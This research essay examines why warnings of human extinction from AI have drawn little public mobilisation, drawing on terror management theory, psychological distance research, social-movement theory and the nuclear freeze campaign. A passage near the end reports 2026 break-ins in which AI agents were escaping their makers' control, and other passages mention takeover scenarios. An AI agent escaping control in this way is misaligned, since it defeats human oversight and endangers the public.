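Trippenbach and colleagues give a different reason for looking away, based on terror management theory, which psychologists developed in the 1980s. According to the theory, knowing that we will die would make us constantly anxious if self-esteem and our worldview did not protect us. A worldview, such as religion or patriotism, does this by making us feel part of something that will outlast us.

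A reminder of death should therefore set off two kinds of defence. People first push the thought away, perhaps by telling themselves that they are healthy or that the warning is exaggerated. Later, when they are no longer consciously thinking about death, they hold more tightly to their worldview and try harder at whatever makes them feel valuable.

Trippenbach and colleagues apply this to the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect it to catch people's attention and then trigger the defences, so that most of the public dismisses it. In a footnote, they suggest that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable of engaging with it". They think people who work on AI safety are unusual in being able to keep such a message in mind and still act on it. They admit that all this is inference.

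The theory's findings have been hard to replicate. In a well-known 1994 experiment, Jeff Greenberg and colleagues had Americans write about either their own death or a neutral subject, and then judge one essay that praised the United States and one that criticised it. People who had written about death more strongly preferred the author who praised their country. The Many Labs 4 project, published in 2022, repeated the experiment with about 1,500 people at 17 laboratories and couldn't reproduce the effect, even where the original authors had advised on the design. Defenders of the theory disputed how the project chose which laboratories to include in its analysis.

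The failed replication in Many Labs 4 weakens terror management theory but doesn't directly test the claim about AI, because the study measured whether people defend their worldview, not whether they avoid a frightening message. Many people do put off making a will or talking about a parent's cancer, even if the theory doesn't explain why.

A more relevant test is whether persuasive messages work less well when they mention death. Of the 248 samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues reviewed, 89 used messages containing the word "death". They found no clear support for the predictions they took from terror management theory. Still, when researchers measured the outcome on the same day, messages that mentioned death had an average effect of 0.16, compared with 0.34 for those that didn't. The uncertainty ranges just overlap, and the messages differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence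 that people may resist a reminder of death at first. Even an effect of 0.16 means that the messages persuaded people slightly, so people were still able to engage with them.

Even if the theory is right, it doesn't clearly predict inaction. Someone who holds more tightly to her worldview after reading about extinction might already believe that billionaires have too much power, or that people have a duty to protect creation. For her, a campaign against AI companies could be a way of defending what she values. Another reader might defend his worldview by insisting that his country must beat China, and the movement would lose him.

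Trippenbach and colleagues also give a counterexample to this explanation. They say *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, succeeded in raising public concern, although it is full of death. If avoiding thoughts of death were enough to make a campaign fail, the film should have failed too. They argue that nuclear war was different because viewers knew about Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War. If so, the obstacle for AI is that its danger is unfamiliar, which is a separate problem from people avoiding thoughts of death.

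The little evidence about AI also suggests that fear doesn't make people look away. In Johanna's experiment, the frightening article made readers more inclined to look for more information. PauseAI recruited best just after the warnings of September 2026. Neither finding shows how most people reacted, and people who found the news unbearable wouldn't have been counted. But some people did engage, so a defence against thoughts of death can't be as universal as Trippenbach and colleagues suggest.

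### Fear without a remedy

The explanation that people lack a remedy they believe in has much better support than the one about death. Efficacy made a difference in the largest review of fear appeals and a bigger one in the six strictest experiments, while the predictions about death have failed most of their tests. But "paralyses" is too strong a word, because when people had no remedy they believed in, fear usually had less effect or none, and rarely made matters worse.

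If so, a campaign could keep warning of the same danger but propose a different remedy. A specific demand brought Sloan to the San Francisco march in July. Near-term harms may also do well in tests partly because their remedies are easier to imagine. It is easy to picture a law that keeps a chatbot from talking to children about suicide, but few people could describe how inspectors would enforce a ban on superintelligence.

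Adding a remedy to a warning may not be enough. MIRI offered readers a march, but few pledged to join it. Some may have doubted that even 100,000 marchers could produce a treaty with China. If so, the problem was response efficacy, or whether people believe an action will work, and a better sign-up form wouldn't have solved it. Campaigners could strengthen that belief by citing past successes, such as the ban on CFCs that one marcher mentioned in London, or by winning something small first.

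An inexpensive experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would randomly assign people to four groups. One would read a warning of extinction, another would read about a specific remedy and a local event in support of it, a third would read both, and the last would read neither. Everyone could then sign up for the event. If Witte is right, the group that read both texts should have far more sign-ups than any other. If thoughts of death are the obstacle, the warning should reduce sign-ups even among people who read about the remedy.

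## Does the danger feel too distant or too abstract to act on?

The danger does feel too distant or abstract to some people, but this explains less of the inaction than campaigners often assume. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans why they disagreed with the one-sentence extinction statement, about a fifth said AI wasn't a threat yet. Slightly more didn't believe AI would cause extinction, and over a third said other problems mattered more. Climate researchers have done the most thorough tests of whether making a danger feel closer gets people to do more about it, and most of their experiments failed to show that it does.

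### Four kinds of distance

Psychological distance is how far off a danger feels. *Climate Change From a Distance* lists four kinds: when an event happens, where, to whom, and whether it happens at all. According to construal level theory, the best-known account of psychological distance, people think about an event more abstractly, in outline rather than in detail, the further away it seems in any of these ways.

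Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, use a friend's wedding to illustrate the idea that people think more abstractly about distant events. A year before the wedding, a guest thinks of well-dressed people and the couple's love for each other. The day before, she thinks about what to wear and how to get there from her hotel.

The table applies the four kinds of distance to extinction and to a child harmed by a chatbot.

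| Distance | Human extinction from AI | A child harmed by a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Forecasts range from a few years to never | Has already happened |
| Place | Everywhere | In a family's home |
| Social closeness | Everyone, but nobody in particular | A teenager with a name and parents |
| Likelihood | Experts disagree widely | Known cases, though rare for any one child |

Extinction would kill the reader's own family and neighbors, so it is not distant in place or social terms. It seems remote mainly because nobody knows when, or whether, it will happen. Yet a retired man in Warsaw with no children may find an American teenager's story more moving, even though he has no personal link to the teenager. In the message test of October 2025, people without children ranked messages about children second of six, so a danger doesn't have to threaten somebody's own family to matter to them.

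### Why one teenager is easier to picture

Trippenbach and colleagues use two findings from psychology to explain the strong public response to chatbot suicides. One is the self-reference effect, the tendency to remember information better when it relates to oneself. A mother who reads about Adam Raine may think of her own son talking to his phone late at night, and remember the story because of it. Nothing in her life resembles the takeover scenarios that Trippenbach and colleagues mention, such as swarms of nanomachines taking people apart molecule by molecule.

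The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. After reading about Raine, the mother can easily think of a case, so she may overestimate how often chatbots contribute to suicides. But nobody can remember a human extinction, and *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) points out that researchers have long suspected this habit makes people neglect new kinds of risk and very rare catastrophes.

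The self-reference effect is about memory, though, and someone who remembers a story doesn't necessarily go to a meeting about it. Availability can also help extinction warnings, because a writer can give readers an example before the event happens. The invented story about a nerve agent, set in the future, moved readers more than true stories about AI did. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves list *An Inconvenient Truth*, the 2006 documentary about climate change, among films that mobilised the public, although much of the damage it warned of lay in the future.

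Most people can also picture an AI takeover because they have seen *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. Trippenbach and colleagues think such films help audiences understand the danger but make it look like a story about killer robots and heroes. If so, the examples of an AI disaster that people already know are hard to take seriously.

### Do people underestimate how fast AI is improving?

Trippenbach and colleagues also blame exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that grows by repeated doubling. Suppose some measure of AI's ability starts at 1 and doubles every six months. After three years, it has doubled six times and reached 64. Someone who sees it rise from 1 to 2 in the first six months, and expects the same increase every six months, will predict 7.

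After a year, the true figure is 4 and her estimate is 3, so she has little reason to notice the mistake. After two years, they are 16 and 5. Most of the gap appears in the third year, when she has less time to react.

Many warnings of extinction involve AI systems that help build better AI systems, a process that could speed itself up. Readers who expect steady progress may dismiss such a story as unrealistic. Trippenbach and colleagues make this argument about *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence. They cite experiments showing that people often mistake accelerating growth for steady growth, even when they are highly educated and know about this bias. But those experiments concern growth in general, and none shows that people with the bias worry less about AI.

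*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) makes a similar assumption. It says AI capabilities double every seven months, which means they more than triple every year, and suggests that AI "may be another example of humanity not understanding the exponential function". It also notes that in 2020 the median prediction on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first general AI system was 2062. That prediction looks late today, but misunderstanding exponential growth is only one of many possible reasons.

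Researchers also disagree about whether the growth is exponential. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to data that others had used to show exponential growth, and found that the fastest growth was already over. AI has kept improving quickly since then instead of slowing down. Still, they understand exponential growth, and other people who expect a slowdown may also be making a forecast rather than misunderstanding how exponential growth works.

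Surveys of when people expect advanced AI give only indirect evidence. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), members of the public and AI researchers both gave 2050 as the median year by which AI systems would have an even chance of having experiences of their own. If the public underestimated AI's growth much more than specialists do, its median should have been later. A minority of the public did give very distant years, which raised the public's average to 2179, compared with 2101 for researchers. The researchers could also be underestimating AI's growth, and an AI system could become dangerous without having any experiences.

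The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked Americans about more relevant systems: AI that matches human experts and superhuman AI. Respondents expected superhuman AI much later than expert-level AI, though very few thought nobody would ever build it. Few thought that expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI. Exponential growth bias would explain those answers, but so would a belief that the step from expert-level to superhuman AI is especially hard.

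Many Americans expect AI to affect them personally. Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative than positive* (2026) reports on a February survey in which people were pessimistic about AI's effect on both their country and themselves over the next 20 years. But a negative effect could be a lost job or a frustrating chatbot, so the survey doesn't show that they expect a catastrophe to affect them.

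### What people say when they reject the warning

The most direct evidence comes from people's own explanations. In 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with the extinction statement and why. Researchers then sorted the answers of the 342 people who disagreed into categories, and one answer could fall into several.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share | Kind of objection |
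|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | Priorities |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23% | Disbelief |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 22% | Distance in time |
| People will keep AI under control | 9% | Disbelief |
| AI has benefits | 9% | Mixed |
| AI isn't capable of causing harm | 5% | Disbelief |
| The fear is science fiction | 3% | Disbelief |
| AI has no physical form | 1% | Disbelief |

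Only the "not yet" reason is clearly about distance. About 74 people gave it, or 7% of everyone surveyed. Many of them seemed to think that if AI couldn't cause extinction today, there was no need to worry about it yet. That conclusion makes sense only if people will have enough warning later and can respond in time. Few respondents stated either assumption.

The danger's apparent distance may also explain why some people put other problems first. Some of them said that those problems were more immediate, and 8% of the people who disagreed gave both "other problems" and "not yet" as reasons. But the statement mentioned pandemics and nuclear war, so comparing AI with other problems was a natural response. Someone can reject the statement because they think nuclear war is a greater danger and still want strict rules for AI.

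Very few people dismissed the warning as science fiction, which counts against the idea that films have made the subject ridiculous. Younger people were more likely than older ones to say that other problems mattered more (43% against 28%), and many of these answers mentioned climate change. Campaigners who hope to recruit young people may therefore have to compete with causes those people already support.

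Rethink Priorities didn't weight this sample to match the population, and people don't always know why they believe what they do. Someone who dislikes the idea of extinction might say healthcare is more urgent because that sounds like a better reason. But the answers come from people reacting to an actual extinction warning, so they are more relevant than a general theory about how minds work.

### Is the death of everyone different from the death of most people?

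People who work on existential risk usually see extinction as far worse than any disaster that leaves survivors, because it would also end humanity's future. Schubert and colleagues tested whether the public agrees, using a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants considered three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then judged whether the difference was larger between the first two or the last two.

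The step from nobody dying to 80% of people dying is larger than the step from 80% to everyone if the deaths themselves matter most, but smaller if the loss of the future matters most. The researchers randomly assigned samples of 1,251 Britons and 855 Americans to different versions of the question, and the table shows how many people judged the second step larger.

| Version | Britain | United States |
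|---|---|---|
| The basic question | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras, not people | 44% | 35% |
| People become unable to have children, but nobody dies | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants will have a wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

Most people evidently thought about the immediate deaths unless something in the question drew their attention to the more distant loss of the centuries that would have followed. Even a short reminder of that loss roughly doubled the share who thought extinction was uniquely bad, so people can understand the point when somebody makes it.

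A warning of extinction doesn't depend on people seeing extinction as uniquely bad. In an earlier American sample, 78% said human extinction would be bad, and most felt strongly that humanity should prevent it. Someone who thinks killing 80% of people is nearly as bad as killing everyone has more than enough reason to want a dangerous technology stopped.

### A likely disaster that still isn't a priority

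*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that Americans saw extinction as a real possibility. In July 2022, before ChatGPT came out, the median participant put the chance of extinction from any cause this century at 5%, close to the 6% from an earlier survey of 80 specialists. But the median participant also said the chance would have to reach 30% before preventing extinction became society's very highest priority.

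Coleman and colleagues then tried to lower that threshold. They first asked half of a new sample of 1,000 Americans how likely the death of a city of one million people would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. The comparison made extinction look worse, and their median threshold for extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% in the other half. Yet both groups gave extinction about the same priority when they weighed it against healthcare, education and other issues.

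A campaigner could therefore persuade people that even a small chance of extinction is intolerable without changing what they want the government to work on. Coleman and colleagues suspect that people's priorities are fairly fixed. A 10-to-15-minute course on weighing probability against consequences didn't change those priorities either.

In a separate ranking of eight issues by 251 Americans, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. But its ranks varied more than those of any other issue. They varied even more than they would have if people had assigned them at random, so many people must have ranked preventing extinction near the top and many others near the bottom. Those who ranked it near the top are the most likely to join a movement.

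These studies concern extinction from any cause, and people's percentages are rough. In a separate 2023 survey, Rethink Priorities found a median estimate of 15% for extinction from AI alone, though the chance of extinction from AI can't be higher than the chance from all causes. But neither figure suggests that the typical American considers the danger too remote to bother with.

### Does a closer danger lead to more climate action?

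Climate campaigners have long worried that people see global warming as something that will happen to others, far away and much later, so they show people flooded streets in their own city instead of polar bears. In *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) reviewed the research and found little evidence to support this approach.

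Many people already see climate change as close. *Do we really think climate change is a distant threat?* (Reynolds, 2024) includes 27 international polls, 12 of which found consistent majorities who thought it was happening or would be within a few years, both in their country and locally. But the answers depend on the question. In one poll, 76% of Americans said climate change affected their everyday life, while in a British one only 21% said it had already affected them significantly.

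We can learn little about AI from those polls, because climate change has visible effects and extinction hasn't happened. The review's other results are more useful. *Most people feel 'psychologically close' to climate change, find researchers* (2023) reports that only 9 of 26 studies linked feeling closer to climate change with doing more about it. In 25 of 30 experiments, researchers failed to show that reducing psychological distance increased action. Some of those 25 may have been too small to detect a small effect, but if distance were the main obstacle, more of them should have found an increase.

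Some studies even found that people who expected serious consequences for society but few for themselves strongly supported climate policy, particularly when they thought poorer countries would suffer. Travis M. similarly found that far more people worried about AI's effects on society than on their own lives.

Van Valkengoed told Grist that people underestimate public support for climate action, perhaps partly because they think everyone else finds climate change remote. If politicians think voters don't care, they are less likely to pass a law, and organisers may not bother to campaign for one. Saying that the public can't relate to extinction from AI could discourage action in the same way, since a frightened person is unlikely to go to a protest if she thinks nobody else is frightened.

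### An experiment in 63 countries

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, compared making climate change feel less distant with ten other approaches. They randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of the approaches or to a control group that read a literary passage. Everyone then answered questions about climate change and policy, and said whether they would share a fact about climate change on social media. They could also do a tedious task, searching lists of numbers for particular combinations. Each page they completed, up to eight, paid for a real tree.

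Of the 11 approaches tested, making climate change feel closer raised belief the most, but by only 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6 points. Evoking negative emotion increased sharing the most, by about 12 points. None of the approaches increased the number of trees people earned, and four appeared to reduce it, including making climate change feel closer.

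The approaches that lowered tree planting also took the longest, so people may have run out of patience before they reached the number task. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each approach took, five approaches increased tree planting, but reducing distance wasn't one of them.

The letter's effect suggests that a danger doesn't have to feel near for people to support acting on it. People had to think about someone who may not be born yet, and policy support rose among nearly everyone, from sceptics to firm believers. Making the danger feel closer also raised support, but did little for sceptics. A campaign about AI might do as well by asking people what they owe their great-grandchildren as by telling them that superintelligence is two years away.

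The gains were small partly because belief in climate change was already at about 86 out of 100. Belief that AI could cause human extinction has more room to grow. Getting people to march would still be harder, since marching takes much more effort than working through a page of numbers.

### Does distance make people think abstractly?

Distance and abstraction are different problems, but construal level theory proposes that distance makes people think more abstractly. Calderon and colleagues tested this with 11,775 people at 78 laboratories. Participants imagined actions that were near or far in time, place, social closeness or likelihood, then chose between concrete and abstract descriptions. Locking a door, for example, could be described concretely as putting a key in the lock or abstractly as securing the house.

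Distance had almost no effect on how abstractly people thought. An influential 1998 experiment had found that distance in time increased abstraction by 0.92 standard deviations, a large effect, but the new figure was 0.08. The effect of distance in place shrank from 0.55 to 0.04, and the effect of likelihood was 0.03. Social distance seemed to make people think more concretely, the opposite of the prediction, but that effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for some answers sounding more positive than others. Another team repeated 20 randomly chosen published experiments on the theory, and 19 failed to replicate.

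Supporters of the theory dispute the 78-laboratory result. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* argues that many participants weren't paying attention or were working in a foreign language, and that some of the instructions were weak or confusing. It also presents a new experiment in which distance in time had an effect. A smaller study partly supports the theory. In *Association between abstraction level and time*, Bausenhart, Ulrich and Kaup (2023) found that people associated abstract words with the future but largely not with the past, which is just as far from the present.

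The dispute matters to campaigners because they may try to make superintelligence concrete by giving it an earlier date. If distance has little effect on how abstract a danger seems, "by 2028" won't make the danger much easier to picture than "by 2060". Loss of control may seem abstract because it is complicated and nothing like it has ever happened, so campaigners would have to explain what it would look like.

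### Writing a disaster into one's own life

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used AI to make unfamiliar dangers personal. Participants told the system about their lives, and it began a story in which a disaster affected them. They continued the story, and the system suggested the next few words whenever they paused. In one experiment, 1,007 Americans either wrote about waiting 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to science funding or were in one of two comparison groups. Another experiment, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites.

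The stories made both dangers feel closer than an expert's text did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. Their effect on support for policy was much less consistent. Compared with the expert's text, they raised support by 0.54 standard deviations for satellite security but only 0.16 for science funding. Compared with a text on an unrelated topic, the rise for science funding was small enough to be due to chance.

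Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected satellites to do better because the subject is less politically divisive. They changed the policy questions between the experiments, which may explain part of the difference. The stories generally had larger effects on people who knew less about the subject, much as Soares's talk at Harvard changed newcomers' minds the most.

About half of Americans agree with neither party on AI, as is also true of satellite security. But by 2026 most people had heard something about AI's dangers, so a campaign about AI would reach fewer people new to the subject. A story about extinction is also harder to write than one about a satellite failure, in which the narrator's card stops working and she can't find her way home. A story about an AI system that breaks into her bank or her child's school would be easier to write, and it would illustrate loss of control in a way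 the narrator survives.

### Too distant, or not believable?

Construal level theory treats an unlikely event as a distant one, which makes it easy to mistake a disagreement about the risk for a failure to imagine it. Suppose two people finish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and neither acts on it. One accepts the argument but assumes the danger won't arrive until her grandchildren's lifetime. The other doubts that a model trained on human writing would develop goals that lead it to kill everyone.

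A vivid story or a forecast that puts the danger sooner might move someone who thinks it will arrive in her grandchildren's time. But to persuade someone who doesn't believe the danger exists, near or far, a campaigner would have to answer his objection or show him evidence.

Trippenbach and colleagues pay little attention to this possibility. They call the case for existential risk logically sound and say it fails because it conflicts with people's lived experience. Yet they also cite research in which both experts and the public consider catastrophic risks from AI unlikely.

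Complete disbelief is fairly rare. In the Rethink Priorities survey with the 15% median, 13% of people said there was no chance that AI would cause extinction, and about 30%, including that 13%, put the chance below 5%. Many of the rest may have partial doubts, and distance could affect how much those doubts influence them. *“Proximising” climate change reconsidered* found in two experiments that people who focused on distant effects of climate change relied more on their scepticism when they judged the risk, while people who focused on nearby effects relied more on their fear. Making a danger feel close may therefore help mobilise people who are both frightened and unsure, but it gives convinced sceptics little reason to change their minds.

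The break-ins of summer 2026 could have moved both readers of the book. They gave the man some evidence and showed the woman that AI agents were already escaping their makers' control.

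## Could the cause lie outside the message?

Much of the cause probably lies outside the message. In June 1982, between 750,000 and a million people marched in New York against nuclear weapons, so a warning of annihilation doesn't rule out a mass movement. The campaign behind that march, the nuclear freeze, began with about as much money as PauseAI's British branch has now. But it could ask people to vote on its one demand in their own towns, and existing churches and peace groups could spread the word. The AI warnings of 2023 had neither a local vote nor an existing network behind them. Politicians have also started to act on AI without a mass movement, which makes it less certain that one is necessary.

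### Is there ever a shortage of worried people?

In the 1960s and early 1970s, American sociologists mostly explained protest as a response to grievances. McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, doubted this because several studies had found little connection between how deprived people felt and whether they protested. They were willing to assume that every society always has enough discontent for a movement. On that assumption, whether a movement forms depends on whether somebody organises the discontent and whether an established group lends money, staff and contacts.

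One of their examples is the campaign for Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. The American Medical Association had claimed that the elderly weren't complaining about their medical care. A lobbying group created by the AFL-CIO, a federation of labour unions, then organised them after the legislation had reached Congress. The elderly needed the money, but no movement grew directly out of that need.

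McCarthy and Zald start from a puzzle that the economist Mancur Olson set out in 1965. When a movement wins something, everyone benefits, including those who stayed at home, so few people have a selfish reason to do the work. Safety from extinction is an especially clear case, because a treaty that prevented it would protect people whether or not they had campaigned for it. Organisers can address this problem by making it easier or more pleasant to take part, and a union with a hired bus and a list of phone numbers can do both.

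According to the theory, movements also grow most easily among people who already belong to the same group or community, such as nurses in a union or neighbours of a data centre who live in the same county. People who fear superintelligence may have nothing else in common, and most will never meet another person who shares the fear unless they go looking.

The British protests fit this explanation quite well, since PauseAI UK found that its turnout followed the hours its organisers put in. Other evidence fits less well. Irreplaceable listed 18 partner organisations on its walkout page, some of them large, but brought only about two dozen people to OpenAI's office in October 2026. PauseAI's new recruits came within days of the September warnings, too soon for any change in its resources to explain. So grievances do matter, at least when they arrive suddenly, and having many partners doesn't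 guarantee a large turnout.

### Why so much of the effort went to insiders

In 2023, a researcher who wanted rules for AI had good reason to think that talking to influential people would be enough. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that OpenAI was publicly calling for governments to license powerful models. The European Union was rushing to adapt its AI Act to these models, and governments were gathering for the Bletchley Park summit.

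There are decent arguments for working with insiders. The rules are technical, and an official can learn more from an hour's briefing than from a placard. A public campaign might also make a nonpartisan issue partisan and lose the support of half the legislature. Even MIRI, which wants a march, warns that a small one can send the wrong message. Working with insiders has also had some success. California's law on catastrophic risks followed an expert report, and PauseAI UK won over dozens of politicians with memos and meetings before it could draw a large crowd to a protest.

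Trippenbach and colleagues would appeal to the public instead, because industry has better access to policymakers when few voters care. An insider strategy therefore works only as long as policymakers are willing to listen.

Nuclear scientists had the same choice after the Second World War, and many both lobbied political leaders and tried to educate the public. "To the village square we must carry the facts of atomic energy," Albert Einstein said in 1946. But in *How to Save the World*, a study of nuclear protest since 1945, Meyer argues that experts usually turn to the public when they are losing the argument among themselves, which suggests "less faith in democracy than desperation". MIRI's history looks similar, with more than two decades of specialist work before a book that warned the general public of human extinction.

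Organising seems to have been a low priority, judging by the few published funding figures. The Future of Life Institute's planned spending on media content is far larger than PauseAI UK's whole budget. Two budgets can't represent a whole field, but the comparison fits Meyer's distinction between kinds of organisation. Some exist mainly to give weight to a small group of leaders. They control their message well and respond quickly, but can't do much for local activists. An institute that publishes open letters is close to this type. Supporters of the 2023 pause letter, for example, only had to sign it, and no local organiser would have called a signatory in Leeds about a meeting.

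If this is right, the flat record before 2026 is weak evidence about whether warnings of extinction can mobilise people, because hardly anyone was trying to mobilise them. But the message may still have contributed indirectly, if donors and researchers avoided mass organising partly because they expected the public to find the subject absurd.

### Did politics leave an opening?

Meyer concludes that changes in politics explain more of the rise and fall of nuclear protest than new tactics and arguments do. Protest grows when officials and experts split over policy and the losing side looks for outside allies. It shrinks when governments seem to be handling the problem, even if they haven't solved it.

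By that account, 2023 was a bad year to start a movement because so many governments seemed to be listening. Governments then became less receptive. The US government began fighting state rules on AI, as CSIS describes, and international summits turned from safety to investment and adoption. In the autumn of 2025, specialists shut out of Washington made two large appeals to the public, the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the Statement on Superintelligence. In September 2026, the split among insiders became obvious when Anthropic staff publicly contradicted their employer's plans, and PauseAI had its best month.

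The theory of political opportunity roughly fits the timing of the protests but not their location. The Trump administration resisted rules for AI more openly than the British government did, yet London had the bigger protests. It is also easy to identify a political opening after a movement has grown. Meyer acknowledges that scholars disagree about how to define and measure political opportunities, so the theory is hard to prove wrong.

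### Who is to blame, and what should people do?

A third explanation lies partly outside the message. Benford and Snow (2000), in *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, review research on how movements describe their cause. They distinguish three tasks: naming a problem and who is responsible for it, proposing a remedy, and giving people a reason to act. A campaign can fail at any of these tasks even if it has chosen the right danger to warn about.

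| Task | Nuclear freeze, 1980–82 | Extinction statement, 2023 | Irreplaceable, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem and blame | An arms race between two superpowers | Risk of extinction, with nobody to blame | AI companies racing ahead for profit |
| Remedy | Both sides stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons | Make the risk "a global priority" | Freeze AI development |
| Reason to act | A vote in your own town | None | A walkout on 20 October |

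The pause letter of March 2023 offered a clearer remedy than the extinction statement by calling for a six-month pause. But it was addressed to AI labs and governments, and ordinary readers could do little except sign it.

The lack of a culprit may have mattered more. Benford and Snow write that movements for political or economic change very often describe a victim and someone who has wronged them. In 2023, the obvious people to accuse of endangering humanity were the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but they had signed the statement. That made it hard for readers to be angry with them, because they seemed to be on the readers' side.

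A movement can grow without perfect agreement about blame, however. The nuclear disarmament movement grew in the 1980s even though, as Benford himself found, its peace groups quarrelled bitterly over whether the main cause of the nuclear threat was moral decline, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism or one of the superpowers.

Benford also found that stressing the severity and urgency of the nuclear threat made activists feel less able to do anything about it. They compensated by talking about duty. People who believe they ought to oppose the bomb whether or not they expect to win can keep going to meetings after a bad year. When activists doubt they can succeed, appealing to duty is an alternative to offering a remedy they believe in, and campaigners who think superintelligence is two years away might need it. But the finding is about people who had already joined, so it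 may not help with recruitment.

### When the people warning are the people building

Unusually, the companies that warned of extinction were building the technology they warned about, and they kept building it. Most Americans have little or no trust in these companies' leaders. Trippenbach and colleagues report that in the five-country survey from 2025, 42% of respondents thought AI developers didn't have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did.

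Critics go further and call the warnings marketing. Saying that a product could end the world makes it sound very powerful, which may appeal to investors. A licensing system like the one OpenAI wanted in 2023 could also burden smaller rivals more than OpenAI. But the warnings could also drive away customers and invite unwelcome regulation, and many of the people who give them have nothing to sell. Bengio and Hinton don't run AI companies, and Coxon gave up his job.

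How the companies' leaders spend their money is better evidence than guesses about their motives, and that evidence is mixed. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is a backer of a political committee that opposes candidates who want to regulate AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in December 2026 he and Sam Altman called for standards to make sure that people "remain in control of the future". Brockman may see no contradiction, since a person can want some rules and oppose others, but a voter who hears both could reasonably stop listening.

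It is much less clear that distrust of the messenger kept people from taking part. Hoes and Gilardi didn't vary who gave the extinction warning in their experiments, and neither did Johanna. When Brodeur and colleagues compared a scientist with a journalist as sources on AI's electricity use, they found almost no difference. A company head might matter more than either, because he has a stake in the issue.

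Distrust can also help a campaign. Irreplaceable quotes company heads against themselves, which can persuade even a reader who distrusts them, as long as she thinks they would know.

### Money on the other side

The AI industry has copied its political strategy from the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC, Fairshake, helped to elect more than 50 candidates in 2024. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Brockman backs an AI super PAC, Leading the Future, as do the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* reported early that year that Leading the Future had raised $125 million to oppose candidates in both parties who favour regulation. The AI industry as a whole had already raised about $150 million, more than a thousand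 times PauseAI UK's annual budget.

The first target was Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly who had co-written a bill to regulate AI. He faced more than $1 million in negative advertising. An analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group told GZERO Media that the ads might be backfiring, because Bores could now present himself as the victim of "a small group of AI oligarchs".

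That sort of spending can frighten a legislator considering sponsoring a bill, but it doesn't stop a student from joining a march. It also came too late to explain why almost nobody marched in 2023 or 2024. The industry was still setting up these committees when Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in November 2025. The money may matter more from now on, since Hashim and colleagues expect spending in 2028 to far exceed spending in the midterms.

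Strong opposition doesn't always weaken a movement, either. President Reagan opposed the nuclear freeze campaign, yet he drew more supporters to it than anyone else did.

### The nuclear freeze

In December 1979 Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, told a meeting of peace activists to make a single demand, that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, she had earlier wanted to pair this with a demand to end foreign interventions, but dropped the second demand. The peace groups were already campaigning for the United States alone to halt, but Forsberg thought most Americans would agree to a halt that bound the Soviets too. "It had to be simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people," she explained in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*.

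Randy Kehler, an organiser in western Massachusetts, had heard a similar proposal in the Senate that autumn. He had been looking for a way to talk to his neighbours about the arms race, which he describes in WGBH's *Nuclear Freeze at the Local Level* as "abstract and distant and complex". Massachusetts lets citizens put advisory questions on the ballot, so his group collected signatures and spent most of 1980 knocking on doors. People who might have ignored a leaflet would talk about a question they were going to vote on. That November the freeze won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted, in an area Ronald Reagan carried the same day.

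The campaign then grew very fast:

- In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings voted for a freeze.
- On 12 June 1982, nearly a million people attended the rally in New York by Wittner's count, or about three quarters of a million according to *Calling to Halt*, a book chapter on the campaign.
- That autumn, voters in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties decided on freeze proposals, which won in nine of the states and all but three of the localities. About a third of the American electorate could take part.

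Wittner also counts 25 national labour unions and more than 370 city councils among the supporters. Kehler told WGBH that headquarters couldn't keep an up-to-date list of the local groups, because new ones kept forming without its help. Donors phoned to ask where to send cheques.

The table sets the campaign beside the AI campaigns of 2023 to 2026.

| | Nuclear freeze | AI campaigns |
|---|---|---|
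| Budget | About $40,000 in the first year | About £100,000 a year (PauseAI UK) |
| Largest rally | 750,000 to a million | About 1,000 |
| Signatures | More than 2.3 million | 134,015 |
| Support in polls | 72% for a freeze | 75% for more regulation, 48% for a pause |

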